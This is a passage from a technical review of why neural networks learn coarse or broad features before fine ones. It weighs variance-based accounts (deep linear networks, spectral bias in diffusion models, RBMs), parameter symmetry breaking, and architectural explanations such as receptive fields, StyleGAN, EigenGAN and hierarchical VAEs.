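Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so two small weights both grow slowly. If they start out equal, their product u = ab obeys

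τ · du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

At first u is tiny and grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, and then it levels off as it approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau followed by a rapid rise. Starting from u₀, the product reaches half its final value at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1).

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. Three modes with strengths 4, 2 and 1, all starting at u₀ = 0.001, reach the halfway point at about 1.04τ, 1.90τ and 3.45τ. When the middle mode is half learned, the strongest is 99.9% learned and the weakest about 4%.

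This order depends on having two layers. In a network with a single weight matrix and the same inputs, a mode of strength s follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so all modes are half learned at the same time, 0.69τ.

The exact solution assumes that the modes start out in separate directions of the hidden layer, so they don't interfere with each other. Saxe and colleagues found that networks starting from small random weights followed nearly the same curves. A network with a non-linear step, trained on 32 items with 1,000 features each, did too, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

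### Broad categories before narrow ones

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as that between animals and plants, before finer ones. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses deep linear networks to explain why.

One of their examples has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose both animals can move, both plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The distinction between animals and plants then has a singular value of about 1.73, because all six properties help separate the two groups. The distinction between canary and salmon has a singular value of 1, because only flying and swimming separate them. From the same starting point as before, the network learns the broad distinction in roughly 60% of the time it needs for the narrow one.

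To check that this holds more generally, they generated artificial data by passing each feature down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of a mutation on every branch. They calculated that the singular values shrink from the broadest splits in the tree to the finest. A deep linear network therefore learns to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species. An earlier simulation of a non-linear network had produced the same sequence.

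The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. Partway through training, the network has learned what animals have in common but not how birds differ from fish, so its estimate that a salmon can fly rises before it falls. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children's belief that worms have bones. A single-layer network doesn't make such mistakes, because each of its estimates moves steadily towards the correct value.

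The tree in these data is a hierarchy of categories, so the network learns its structure in order of category level. But the network receives only a table of items and properties, and nothing in the table represents levels. The same equations apply to data without a hierarchy. If the items form a ring in which each one resembles its neighbours, the modes are waves sorted from low frequency to high, and the network learns them in order of spatial scale.

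### Why strong patterns survive noise

Variance also predicts what a forward-backward experiment preserves. Take a single direction in the data, and suppose that the data's position x along it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance λ. Adding noise gives

y = x + σ · noise,

where the noise has variance 1. (This is the earlier formula for x_t divided by √a_t, with σ² = (1 − a_t)/a_t, so an a_t of 0.01 corresponds to a σ of about 10.)

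The variance of y is λ + σ², and its covariance with x is λ. The best estimate of x is y multiplied by the covariance and divided by the variance:

estimate of x = [λ / (λ + σ²)] · y.

*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) describes how the ideal denoiser for Gaussian data splits an image into its principal components and shrinks each one by a factor that depends on how its variance compares with the noise variance σ². The denoiser keeps components whose variance is well above σ² and almost erases those whose variance is well below it.

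A diffusion model draws a random sample instead of returning the best estimate, so it adds fresh variation equal to the remaining uncertainty, which has variance λσ²/(λ + σ²). This brings the variance of the new sample x′ back up to λ. Since the fresh variation is unrelated to x, the covariance between x and x′ is the shrinkage factor times λ. Dividing by the variance λ gives

correlation between x and x′ = λ / (λ + σ²).

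The factor by which the denoiser shrinks a component is therefore also the correlation between the original and the sample that comes back. For three components with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01, it takes these values:

| Noise σ | Variance 100 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
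| 100 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The correlation falls to one half when σ² equals λ, which happens at σ = 10, 1 and 0.1 for the three components. At σ = 1, the strongest component comes back almost unchanged and the weakest is essentially new.

In this account, high-variance components always survive more noise than low-variance ones, because λ/(λ + σ²) increases with the component variance λ at every noise level σ. The curves for two components therefore never cross, whereas in the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM) they cross near the class transition. Forward-backward experiments on ImageNet can use this difference to test the two accounts against each other.

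The accounts also differ in how abrupt the change is as noise increases. For any Gaussian component, σ has to increase ninefold to lower the correlation from 0.9 to 0.1, so there is no sharp threshold. However, a sharp class transition doesn't prove that the data contain a tree of parts. Sclocchi and colleagues cite earlier studies of data without a hierarchy, in which two separate clusters merge as the noise increases, and this merging also marks a boundary between two stages of the diffusion process.

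### Why coarse patterns come first in photographs

The view connects variance to coarse and fine detail through the statistics of photographs, whose variance falls steeply with spatial frequency, roughly as a power law. Sclocchi and colleagues credit two studies with pointing out that diffusion models therefore work from coarse to fine: *Generative modelling with inverse heat dissipation* by Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022), and *Diffusion models generate images like painters* by Wang and Vastola (2023).

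The link follows from the shrinkage factor. If the variance at frequency k is k^(−α), the noise overtakes the signal where k^(−α) = σ², which is at

k = σ^(−2/α).

Frequencies below this value mostly survive and those above it are mostly lost, so noise acts as a low-pass filter. If α = 2, doubling σ halves the highest frequency that survives. Generation reverses this process, so as the noise falls, the model determines the broad layout first and then progressively finer patterns.

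This explanation doesn't depend on images containing objects. It would apply equally well to random cloudy textures with the same spectrum, which Sclocchi and colleagues used as the Gaussian comparison in their study of correlated blocks. In those textures, the distance over which changes were correlated kept growing up to the maximum noise, whereas in photographs it peaked before that. A power-law spectrum is therefore enough to produce a coarse-to-fine order, but it doesn't explain the peak in photographs.

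### Spectral bias during the training of diffusion models

The argument so far has assumed an ideal denoiser, but a real one has to learn its task. The tendency to learn high-variance components first is called spectral bias. Wang and Pehlevan derived it for linear denoisers with a separate weight matrix for each noise level. At noise level σ, the weights for a component of variance λ approach their final values at a rate proportional to σ² + λ.

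They then calculated what the partly trained model would generate. A component takes time roughly proportional to 1/λ to reach the right variance in the generated images, so one with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. Here even a single-layer model learns the highest-variance components first, because its inputs are noisy images whose components have unequal variances.

They suggest this could explain some familiar errors in generated pictures, such as malformed finger joints and letter strokes. These details have low variance, so the model may not have finished learning them when training stops.

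Wang and Pehlevan tested the prediction on non-linear networks. They first trained a fully connected network, in which every unit can receive input from the whole image, on artificial Gaussian data. The learning time was proportional to λ^(−α), with α between 1.05 and 1.13, close to the predicted value of 1. They then trained a larger fully connected network on small photographs of faces. The outline of a face appeared before the finer details, but learning time depended less strongly on variance. For components whose variance had to grow during training, α was 0.48, so a tenth of the variance meant only about three times the learning time. For components whose variance had to shrink, which were much more numerous, α was 0.35.

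The prediction failed for convolutional U-Nets, the networks most often used in image diffusion models. Early in training, a U-Net produced small, locally coherent patches but no outline of a face. All the components that had to grow did so at about the same time, giving an α of roughly 0. Wang and Pehlevan attribute this mainly to the small filters, which tie many frequencies together. Convolutional networks with four channels still learned strong components first, while those with 128 channels learned nearly all components at once.

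This seriously weakens the claim that variance determines the order in which practical image models learn patterns. It weakens the claim about noise less. Noise hides weak components first, so a U-Net that learned every component at once would still lose the weak ones first in a forward-backward experiment.

A more recent theory, from *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026), applies spectral bias to memorisation. Diffusion models first learn to produce new images and only much later begin to copy their training examples. The theory explains this delay using a matrix that records, for each pair of noisy training images, how strongly a training step on one affects the network's output for the other. The network learns the eigenvectors of this matrix in order of decreasing eigenvalue.

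They found that the relevant eigenvalues form two groups. The large ones correspond to features that the whole dataset shares. Each is proportional to the variance of the noisy data along one principal component, the same combination of signal and noise that sets the learning rate in Wang and Pehlevan's model. The small ones correspond to the noise added to individual images, and they form a separate group because training repeats each image many times with different noise.

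In the simplest version of the theory, the learning time for the second group grows in proportion to the number of training images, while the time for the first group stays about the same. Ten times as many images should therefore delay memorisation about tenfold. Urfin and colleagues found the same two groups in U-Nets trained on photographs of celebrities. When they penalised the second group during training, the U-Nets memorised less, which is good evidence that this part of the spectrum causes memorisation.

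The two studies' U-Net results are compatible. A dataset's shared features could all emerge at about the same time, as Wang and Pehlevan observed, and still emerge long before the memorised ones.

Urfin and colleagues could solve their equations exactly only for "lazy" networks, the kind that needed exponentially many examples to learn the RHM. The exact version of the variance account therefore applies to a kind of training that needs very many examples to learn data with a deep hierarchy of parts.

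### Principal components in restricted Boltzmann machines

The RBM fits this view best. Decelle and Furtlehner (2020), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory*, analyse a version whose visible and hidden units both follow normal distributions, and show that it learns the principal components of its data. Let s be the variance of the data along a component, and let σ_v² and σ_h² be the variances of the visible and hidden units when nothing connects them. After training, the singular value w of the weight matrix for that component satisfies

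w² = (s − σ_v²) / (σ_v² · σ_h² · s) if s is greater than σ_v², and w = 0 otherwise.

With both unit variances set to 1, a data variance of 100 gives a w² of 0.99, a variance of 2 gives 0.5, and a variance of 1 or less gives 0. The RBM leaves out any component whose variance is σ_v² or less, because the visible units already have variance σ_v² in every direction and connecting them to hidden units can only add to it.

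The formula closely resembles the one for denoising. If s consists of a signal of variance λ plus pixel noise of variance σ_v², then w² is proportional to λ/(λ + σ_v²), which is the factor by which the ideal denoiser shrinks a component.

According to *Spectral Dynamics of Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2017), an RBM's singular vectors rotate during training until they line up with the principal components of the data.

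Toledo-Marin and colleagues liken this alignment to hierarchical learning. They tested the idea on an RBM trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one condition, they rotated the two singular vectors with the largest singular values by 180 degrees. In the other, they kept the five leading vectors fixed and made ten rotations among randomly chosen vectors from the rest. Rotating the leading vectors changed the whole image, while rotating the others changed it only locally. They concluded that the vectors correspond to different levels of a feature hierarchy and connected this with the loss of rotational symmetry during training.

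The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Toledo-Marin and colleagues show the effect on sample images but do not measure abstraction, for instance by using a classifier to count how often each kind of rotation turned one digit into another. The two conditions also differ in the size of the disturbance. Vectors with large singular values contribute most to the signal that each pixel receives, so rotating them should change more pixels whether or not they represent anything abstract. A fairer test would adjust the rotations until both changed the signal by the same amount. The experiment shows only that leading vectors have large and widespread effects, which can be described in terms of variance and spatial scale.

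### Variance and semantic level

The main difficulty for this view is that a pattern with large variance need not be at a high semantic level. Saxe and colleagues found that, in their own model, broad categories have the strongest modes only if members of a broad category resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Some data do not meet this condition.

Suppose there are two broad categories, each with two middle-level categories, each with two specific kinds. Two kinds in the same middle-level category have a similarity of 0.6, and kinds from different broad categories have a similarity of 0. If middle-level categories within the same broad category are opposites in many respects, with a similarity of −0.3, the variance is 1.0 for the broad distinction, 2.2 for the middle one and 0.4 for the narrowest, so the network will learn the middle level first. Saxe and colleagues suggest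 that such a structure could explain why people often learn to name birds before animals or robins. Other properties, such as being male or female, cut across the hierarchy and link animals from many branches.

The view can explain why models learn broad categories first when those categories have the most variance, but it doesn't explain why they have the most variance. Explaining that requires a further account of the data, which might be that the data is hierarchical.

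The linear theory also ignores most of what is in a picture. Wang and Pehlevan show that a linear denoiser depends on its training data only through their mean and covariance. It would train in exactly the same way on face photographs as on random Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. This supports the claim that a learning order can arise without parts, but it also means that the order contains no information about what distinguishes a real eye from a dark smudge of the right size.

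Some classes have no linear signal. For example, images might have two pixels, each equally likely to be black or white, with the class depending on whether they match. Each pixel is black half the time in both classes, so neither is correlated with the class. The class has a singular value of zero, so a deep linear network will never learn it, although a non-linear network can. Many distinctions between objects may similarly depend on how parts are combined.

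A defender of the view could rank directions by their variance in a network's hidden activations instead of in the pixels, and "leopard" might well rank high there. But those activations are a product of training, so the defender would also have to explain why "leopard" came to have so much variance in them.

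## The view that symmetry breaking produces the hierarchy

The strength of a pattern can determine when a network learns it, but the long plateaus before the network learns each pattern come from its architecture, since they disappear when there is only one weight matrix. Symmetry breaking is a proposed explanation for those plateaus, and its supporters think it also explains why the layers of a trained network differ.

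### Why identical neurons stay identical

Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons:

y = a₁ · h(w₁x) + a₂ · h(w₂x)

Here h is the non-linear step, each w is a neuron's incoming weight and each a is its outgoing weight. Swapping the two neurons only changes the order of the addition, so y stays the same for every x. A change to the weights that never alters the output is called a parameter symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) uses a swap of neurons as its first example.

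Now suppose that the two neurons start out identical. Each training step changes a neuron's incoming weight in proportion to error · a · h′(wx) · x, where h′ is the slope of h, and its outgoing weight in proportion to error · h(wx). Both neurons have the same a and w, so they receive the same updates and stay identical. The network then computes 2a · h(wx), which one neuron could compute. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) proves that two neurons with equal incoming weights keep them equal only if their outgoing weights match too.

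In practice, random starting weights make the neurons differ by a small amount d. Swapping the neurons turns d into −d and leaves the error unchanged, so if their average stays fixed, a small d can change the error only in proportion to d². The force separating the neurons is then proportional to d, which makes it tiny while they are nearly identical. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) shows that the error has a local plateau wherever two neurons in a layer coincide.

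Many training procedures also penalise large weights, which pulls similar neurons together. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 have squares that add up to 2.5, while two weights of 1 have squares that add up to 2. This extra penalty also grows as d², so the neurons diverge (symmetry breaking) if separating them would lower the error by more than it raises the penalty, and otherwise merge (symmetry restoration). Random noise in training can also pull neurons together. In a two-neuron example from *Stochastic Collapse* (2023), this happened faster at higher learning rates, up to a threshold beyond which the neurons no longer merged.

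When neurons specialise, the symmetry breaks in the weights, not in the network's design. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) points out that the exact swap symmetry survives. Exchanging an edge detector and a colour detector, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged.

### One mechanism for three hierarchies

Ziyin and colleagues propose that hierarchies in training time, in model complexity and across layers are "primarily determined by parameter symmetry breaking and restoration". They argue that a network jumps between states with different amounts of symmetry during training. Its complexity depends on how many of its neurons are distinct, and this complexity settles at a level that suits the task. Early layers break symmetries to separate features, and later layers restore them to discard irrelevant detail.

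To test the claim about training time, they trained a "student" network to copy the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. Both had five layers with 64 units each. The student started with weights near zero and trained on 300 examples for 50,000 steps, with no penalty on its weights. They sorted the student's first-layer neurons by the size of their weights and tracked the distance between the two neurons in each of the 63 neighbouring pairs, which was initially about 0.0001. The loss fell rapidly when paired neurons moved apart and stayed nearly flat in between. Two other choices of non-linear step gave similar results.

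The timing fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish that symmetry breaking causes the hierarchy. Neurons whose weights are all near zero are also near one another, so a student can hardly learn anything complicated without some pairs separating. The variance account also predicts similar plateaus and drops. In the two-weight equations that Saxe and colleagues solved, flipping the signs of both weights a and b leaves their product unchanged, and the plateau is the time the weights take to leave the symmetric point a = b = 0. Symmetry explains why there is a plateau, but the order in which plateaus end depends on the strength of each mode.

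*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to convolutional and attention-based networks. In their theory, networks learn solutions that need few hidden units before solutions that need more. This supports a link between training time and complexity, although a solution that needs few units may still represent something very abstract.

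To test the claim about complexity, Ziyin and colleagues varied the task. Student networks ended up with more nearly identical neurons when the teacher network was smaller, the data noisier, or the inputs weaker. Two image transformers, with about 80 million and 300 million parameters, had similar degrees of symmetry in their attention layers. These results suggest that symmetry helps a network adjust its effective size, but also that the data determine how much symmetry breaks.

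### Symmetry across the layers

The best evidence about layers comes from an experiment in which Ziyin and colleagues removed a network's parameter symmetries. They trained an ordinary ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, and a version without the symmetries on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and compared the activations for ten images from each class. Late in training, an image classifier often gives all images of a class nearly the same activations in its last layers, which researchers call neural collapse. In the ordinary network, activations for images of the same class had become nearly alike, but in the altered one they still differed considerably.

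This is good evidence that parameter symmetry helps a classifier discard differences within a class. It is weaker evidence about compositional level, because a network could give all leopards the same activations without representing their eyes and heads in earlier layers.

They also trained a five-layer, fully connected network with 512 neurons per layer on CIFAR-10. They measured the rank of each layer's activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary, and counted the separated pairs of neurons. Both measures rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, and the same pattern appeared with photographs of house numbers. They call the match strong evidence that symmetry may drive hierarchical representations.

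The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two measurements are related by definition. Identical neurons have identical activations, so a layer with only 100 distinct neurons cannot have a rank above 100. A lower rank also doesn't imply greater abstraction, since a layer that discarded useful information at random would have a lower rank too.

In their section on alternative views, they concede that symmetry alone is often insufficient. Neural collapse, for example, also depends on regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. They also accept that some of the phenomena can occur without symmetry, and that a more general property, such as the topology of the system, may explain both cases. Even if symmetry is not the usual cause of hierarchies, they think engineers could use it to create them on purpose, for instance by multiplying a layer's weights by an extra trainable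 number.

Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, give some reason for caution about such designs. They varied the weight symmetries of small networks learning a coarse-graining step from physics, and found that both overconstrained and overly complex networks generalised poorly.

### From one well to two in a restricted Boltzmann machine

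The RBM starts with a different symmetry. Engineers usually draw each starting weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The probability of drawing a particular weight matrix then depends only on the sum of its squared entries. Rotating the matrix doesn't change that sum, so all its rotated versions are equally likely and no direction is special.

Toledo-Marin and colleagues checked whether training on handwritten digits destroys this symmetry. They applied many random rotations to the singular vectors of RBMs with 500 to 3,000 hidden units and compared the distribution of the weights before and after. The rotations changed the distribution in the trained RBMs, so it was no longer rotationally symmetric. But almost any successful training would break the symmetry. Digits have ink in some places and not others, so a trained RBM has to favour some directions,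 whether or not it has learned a hierarchy.

They also studied the RBM's energy, a number that is low for probable configurations and high for improbable ones. Let z be the position along the mode with the largest singular value. After averaging over the other modes and leaving out some terms that tilt the curve, the energy has the form

E(z) = A · z² + B · z⁴,

with B positive. The visible and hidden units can only be 0 or 1, which keeps z near the centre and makes A larger. The singular value grows during training and makes A smaller. While A is positive, the energy has one minimum, at z = 0. When A becomes negative, the centre turns into a hump between two minima. With A = −2 and B = 1, for example, they are at z = −1 and z = 1.

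Toledo-Marin and colleagues inferred from the positions of the data and of generated samples that this change from one well to two happened early in training. The wells were unequal because the tilting terms favour one side. Physicists call symmetry breaking explicit when the energy itself is asymmetric, and spontaneous when the energy is symmetric but the system still ends up on one side. Toledo-Marin and colleagues describe the breaking in their RBMs as generally explicit. They followed only the leading mode, so they observed one split and not a hierarchy.

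*Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues, 2024) works out how several splits follow one another. In a simple case, the data are black-and-white images, each made with two coin tosses. The first toss decides whether three quarters of the pixels match a fixed template or its negative, and the second does the same for the remaining quarter, so the images form four clusters.

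At first, the RBM's samples form a single cloud. Its weights grow exponentially along both templates, at rates proportional to each template's share of the pixels, so the rate for the large template is three times that for the small one. When the weights along the large template reach a critical size, the cloud splits in two, one half for each result of the first toss. Each half splits again after about three times as long. Bachtis and colleagues also found sharp transitions in RBMs trained on real datasets.

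The coin tosses are independent, and neither template is a part or a kind of the other, even though the splits look like a tree with two branches and four twigs when drawn. The large template comes first only because it accounts for more variance. If the second toss controlled three quarters of the pixels, the levels of the tree would be reversed.

### How a generated sample commits to an outcome

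A diffusion model can break a symmetry while it generates, when its weights no longer change. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, illustrate this with a dataset of just two points, −1 and +1, which are equally likely. Let x be the position of a noisy example and θ the strength of the original in it, which is √a_t in the earlier formula and rises from 0 to 1 as the model removes noise. The ideal denoising program adds some random movement at each step but also pushes x in a definite direction. That push is zero where

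(1 + θ²) · x = 2θ · tanh(θx / (1 − θ²)).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The left side of the equation is a straight line. When θ is small, the line and the curve meet only at x = 0, and the program pushes every sample back towards the centre. They meet at two more points once the curve is steeper than the line at x = 0, which happens when θ exceeds √(√2 − 1), or about 0.644. Solving the equation gives these values:

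| Strength of original (θ) | Strength of noise | Push on a sample near 0 | Stable positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.87 | Back to 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | Away from 0 | −0.70 and 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | Away from 0 | −0.95 and 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | Away from 0 | −1.00 and 1.00 |

The equation is symmetric between left and right at every noise level, so the breaking is spontaneous. The random movements around the critical point mostly determine which side a sample ends up on. The program reverses earlier movements, and later ones rarely move the sample to the other side.

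The distance between the points determines when the split happens. The same calculation gives a critical θ of 0.35 for points at −2 and +2, and 0.88 for points at −0.5 and +0.5. In a dataset that combines both pairs along two independent directions, samples would split first along the direction of the wider pair, which has more variance, while the noise is still strong. The same ordering occurs in the RBM.

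Raya and Ambrogioni also looked for this behaviour in diffusion models trained on digits and photographs. They skipped the noisiest steps and started from random noise at a later point. Image quality stayed roughly the same up to a certain starting point, then fell sharply. This suggests that the earliest steps have very little effect on the final image. They then improved the late start by drawing the first noisy image from a normal distribution fitted to noisy training images. For small images of celebrity faces generated in ten steps, this lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 26.8 to 11.1.

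In a more direct test, they followed the energy-like quantity that guides the samples along curves between pairs of generated images. It changed from one well to two, but significantly later than the point where skipping steps began to harm quality. They concluded that real datasets produce several splits at different times. An early split affects the whole distribution, and later ones separate individual images. They did not identify what each split separated, so the experiment does not show whether the order follows categories, parts or variance.

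### Whether the two kinds of symmetry are related

The symmetry of the weights comes from the network's design, which makes two neurons interchangeable whatever the data. The points −1 and +1 are interchangeable because of the data, and the ideal denoiser for them has no neurons to swap. Evidence that neurons separate during training therefore does not show that a sample's outcome is decided in stages during generation, or vice versa.

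They share some mathematics. In both cases, a central state becomes unstable when a coefficient changes sign, and small random differences then grow. The RBM is a closer link because the growth of its weights directly causes the distribution of samples to split. But an RBM's distribution splits once, during training, while a diffusion model's samples go through the split every time the model generates.

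Neither symmetry is enough to fix the order in which features are learned. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks as a Result of Explicit Symmetry Breaking* (Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner, 2026) shows why by separating architectural symmetries, which come from the network's design, from contingent ones, which exist only while the task leaves something undecided. Its simplest model has to learn two features with strengths of 1.2 and 0.8, and it represents each strength as a product a · b. Doubling a and halving b leaves the product unchanged both before and after learning. This architectural symmetry is the same for both features, so it does not determine which one the model learns first.

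If the task specifies only the first feature, the second can take any value, which is a contingent symmetry. Specifying the second feature as well breaks this symmetry explicitly, because it changes the task. But one could equally specify the second feature first, and Ersoy and colleagues note that "the ordering need not be unique".

In their model, the penalty on large weights can determine the order in which features appear. Increasing a feature's product from zero reduces the error at a rate equal to the feature's strength η and raises the penalty at a rate of βs, where β is the overall penalty and s is the feature's share of it. The feature therefore appears only when β is below η/s. If s is 1 for both features and β falls, the stronger one appears at β = 1.2 and the weaker one at β = 0.8. If s is instead 3 for the stronger feature, its threshold drops to 0.4 and the weaker feature appears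 first, although the architectural symmetries are the same in both cases.

Ersoy and colleagues derive these results for linear networks and have not tested the full mechanism in non-linear ones. A useful experiment would be to train a non-linear network with and without its parameter symmetries and record the order in which features appear. Ziyin and colleagues have a method for removing the symmetries, but their ResNet18 comparison used only the networks' final representations. If features appeared in the same order without the symmetries, symmetry breaking could explain the plateaus in training but not that order.

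## The view that the design of each model supplies its order

Interchangeable neurons have no built-in order, but many other parts of a model's design do. Engineers decide how far apart two pixels can be for a given layer to combine them, where random numbers enter a generator, and what kind of noise a diffusion model has to remove. If those choices already sort features, the three orderings may look alike only because engineers tend to work from coarse to fine, and not because a common process produces them.

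### How much of the image a unit can use

In a convolutional network with 3-by-3 filters, a unit in the first layer depends on a patch of the image 3 pixels wide, called its receptive field. A unit in the second layer combines a 3-by-3 block of first-layer units, and the outer units in that block cover one more pixel on each side, so its receptive field is 5 pixels wide. The receptive field is 7 pixels wide in the third layer and 2n + 1 pixels wide in the nth.

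Most image classifiers also downsample, shrinking their feature maps from layer to layer. If every layer moves its filter two positions at a time, neighbouring units are 2 pixels apart after the first layer, 4 after the second and 8 after the third. Each layer then adds twice as much to the receptive field as the layer before it, and its width after n layers is 2^(n+1) − 1.

| Layers | Width without downsampling | Width with halving at every layer |
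|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 9 | 31 |
| 5 | 11 | 63 |
| 7 | 15 | 255 |

Suppose a leopard's head is 50 pixels wide. If every layer halves the resolution, the first units that can depend on the whole head are in the fifth layer. Without downsampling, they are in the 25th. Real classifiers fall in between because they downsample only at some layers. A detector for whole heads therefore cannot come before the detectors for edges, whatever images the network is trained on.

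But the receptive field only sets an upper limit on the size of the features a unit can detect. A unit in the last layer can still respond to a single edge in a small part of its patch. The limit also applies only to spatial scale, so it doesn't explain why a late layer should separate leopards from jaguars, which differ mainly in fine detail.

The order also depends on the type of network. A U-Net, for example, shrinks its feature maps towards the middle and then enlarges them again. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that the low-resolution middle blocks can process only limited fine detail, while the blocks near the input and output handle it better. Spatial scale in a U-Net therefore rises and then falls from input to output.

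### What untrained networks already show

Untrained networks are a useful control because their weights are random rather than learned from data. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) used an untrained version of VGG, a standard image classifier, to generate textures that matched a sample texture in chosen layers. Matching more layers organised small local patterns into larger structures. So a progression from small patterns to large ones does not require training.

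Probes can also succeed on untrained networks. In *What shapes feature representations* (2020), probes could read colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 classifiers significantly more often than chance. On one set of images, where chance accuracy was 4.3%, probes identified both shape and texture with over 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% from ResNet-50. A probe's success in reading shape from a trained network's upper layers is therefore weak evidence of learning without a comparison to the same probe on an untrained copy.

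Early layers may change particularly little during training. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning* (2024) recounts a 2019 comparison in which Kornblith and colleagues measured the similarity between the activations of trained and untrained networks on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was slightly above 0.8 for the first layer of a ten-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The 2024 study found that the first layer of a ResNet can also stay very close to its random starting point. A random 3-by-3 filter can hardly hold anything but simple features, so it is less surprising that first layers hold them.

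### Separate inputs for each layer of a generator

In a typical GAN, the latent vector enters only at the first layer, so the design gives no reason for one latent direction to be more abstract than another. In StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila introduced in 2019, a small network first converts the latent vector into a second vector, called the style code. The generator builds the image at increasing resolutions, from 4 by 4 up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and at each resolution a separate learned step turns the style code into a strength and an offset for every feature map. An engineer can therefore feed one code to the coarse resolutions and another to the fine ones to produce a face with the pose of one person and the colouring of another.

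He, Kan and Shan (2021), in *EigenGAN*, made this separation more explicit. Their generator has six blocks that each double the resolution, ending at 256 by 256 pixels, and each block has its own six random numbers. If z_i holds the numbers for block i, the generator adds the following to that block's features, after a simple transformation:

φ_i = U_i L_i z_i + μ_i

The columns of U_i are six perpendicular directions, the diagonal matrix L_i sets the strength of each, and μ_i is a fixed offset. The generator learns all three during training, so no one specifies what each direction should control.

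In the model trained on photographs of celebrities, the last block controlled hue, the one before it controlled hair colour, and the middle blocks controlled face shape and pose. The earliest blocks, which He et al. call "deep" because they count from the image, controlled more complicated attributes, such as gender. He et al. also used a classifier to check how much information the directions contained about labelled attributes. The best direction for gender contained 57% of the information in the gender label, compared with 55% for smiling, 38% for black hair and 33% for eyeglasses.

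He and colleagues write that the interpretability "comes from the special design of layer-wise subspace embedding", and they tested this by removing the subspaces. When they added the random numbers directly to each block's features, these numbers controlled only minor variations, while the ordinary noise at the generator's input controlled the major ones. Giving every layer its own input is therefore not enough to let those inputs control the major variations. This is good evidence that the design determines where the generator puts its controls, but it doesn't explain why the last block controls hue, a very coarse feature that affects the whole image.

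### Why stacking latent variables is not enough

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generative model with an encoder, which estimates a latent code from an image, and a decoder, which turns a code into an image. A hierarchical VAE stacks several codes. To generate an image x, it draws the top code z_L, then draws each lower code using the one above it, down to z₁. The decoder then draws x from z₁. One might expect the top code to hold the class and the lower codes to hold the parts.

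Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, proved that the upper codes are redundant in a perfectly trained model. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, and the average of this bound equals

−KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(p_data(x) ‖ p(x)) − H(p_data).

Here q is the encoder's distribution, p is the model's, and p_data is the real images'. Each KL term measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only if they are identical. H is the entropy of the data, which training can't change. At the maximum, both mismatches are therefore zero, so the encoder assigns the correct probabilities to the codes and the decoder does the same for images given z₁.

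A program can then encode any image into z₁, decode z₁ into a new image, and repeat. Because both steps use the correct probabilities, the images will eventually follow the data distribution, provided that the chain can get from any kind of image to any other. This procedure does not use the codes from z₂ to z_L. Zhao and colleagues tried it with a three-level VAE trained on handwritten digits, and the bottom code alone produced digits of about the same quality as the full model.

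They also argue that the usual building blocks make a hierarchy of parts hard to learn. Most hierarchical VAEs draw each code from a normal distribution whose mean depends only on the codes above it. A normal distribution has one peak, but the parts of an object often come in distinct alternatives, such as a head seen in profile or from the front.

To see what each level had learned, they varied the random numbers at one level and held the others fixed. On both handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, nearly all the variation came from the top level and the lower levels made only minor local changes, so the levels had not divided the features between them. This does not contradict the theorem, because the bottom code can contain everything needed for the image and still get almost all of it from the code above.

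Zhao and colleagues then built a model with no hierarchy among its codes, all of which are independent and normally distributed. They connected one code to the image through a shallow network and the others through progressively deeper ones, assuming that more abstract features need more computation. For handwritten digits, the shallowest code controlled stroke width, the next controlled the digit's width and tilt, and the deepest mostly controlled which digit it was. For faces, the codes controlled, from shallowest to deepest, ambient colour, skin and hair colour, identity, and pose and general structure. These descriptions come from looking at generated images, so the experiment doesn't measure how cleanly the codes separate the features.

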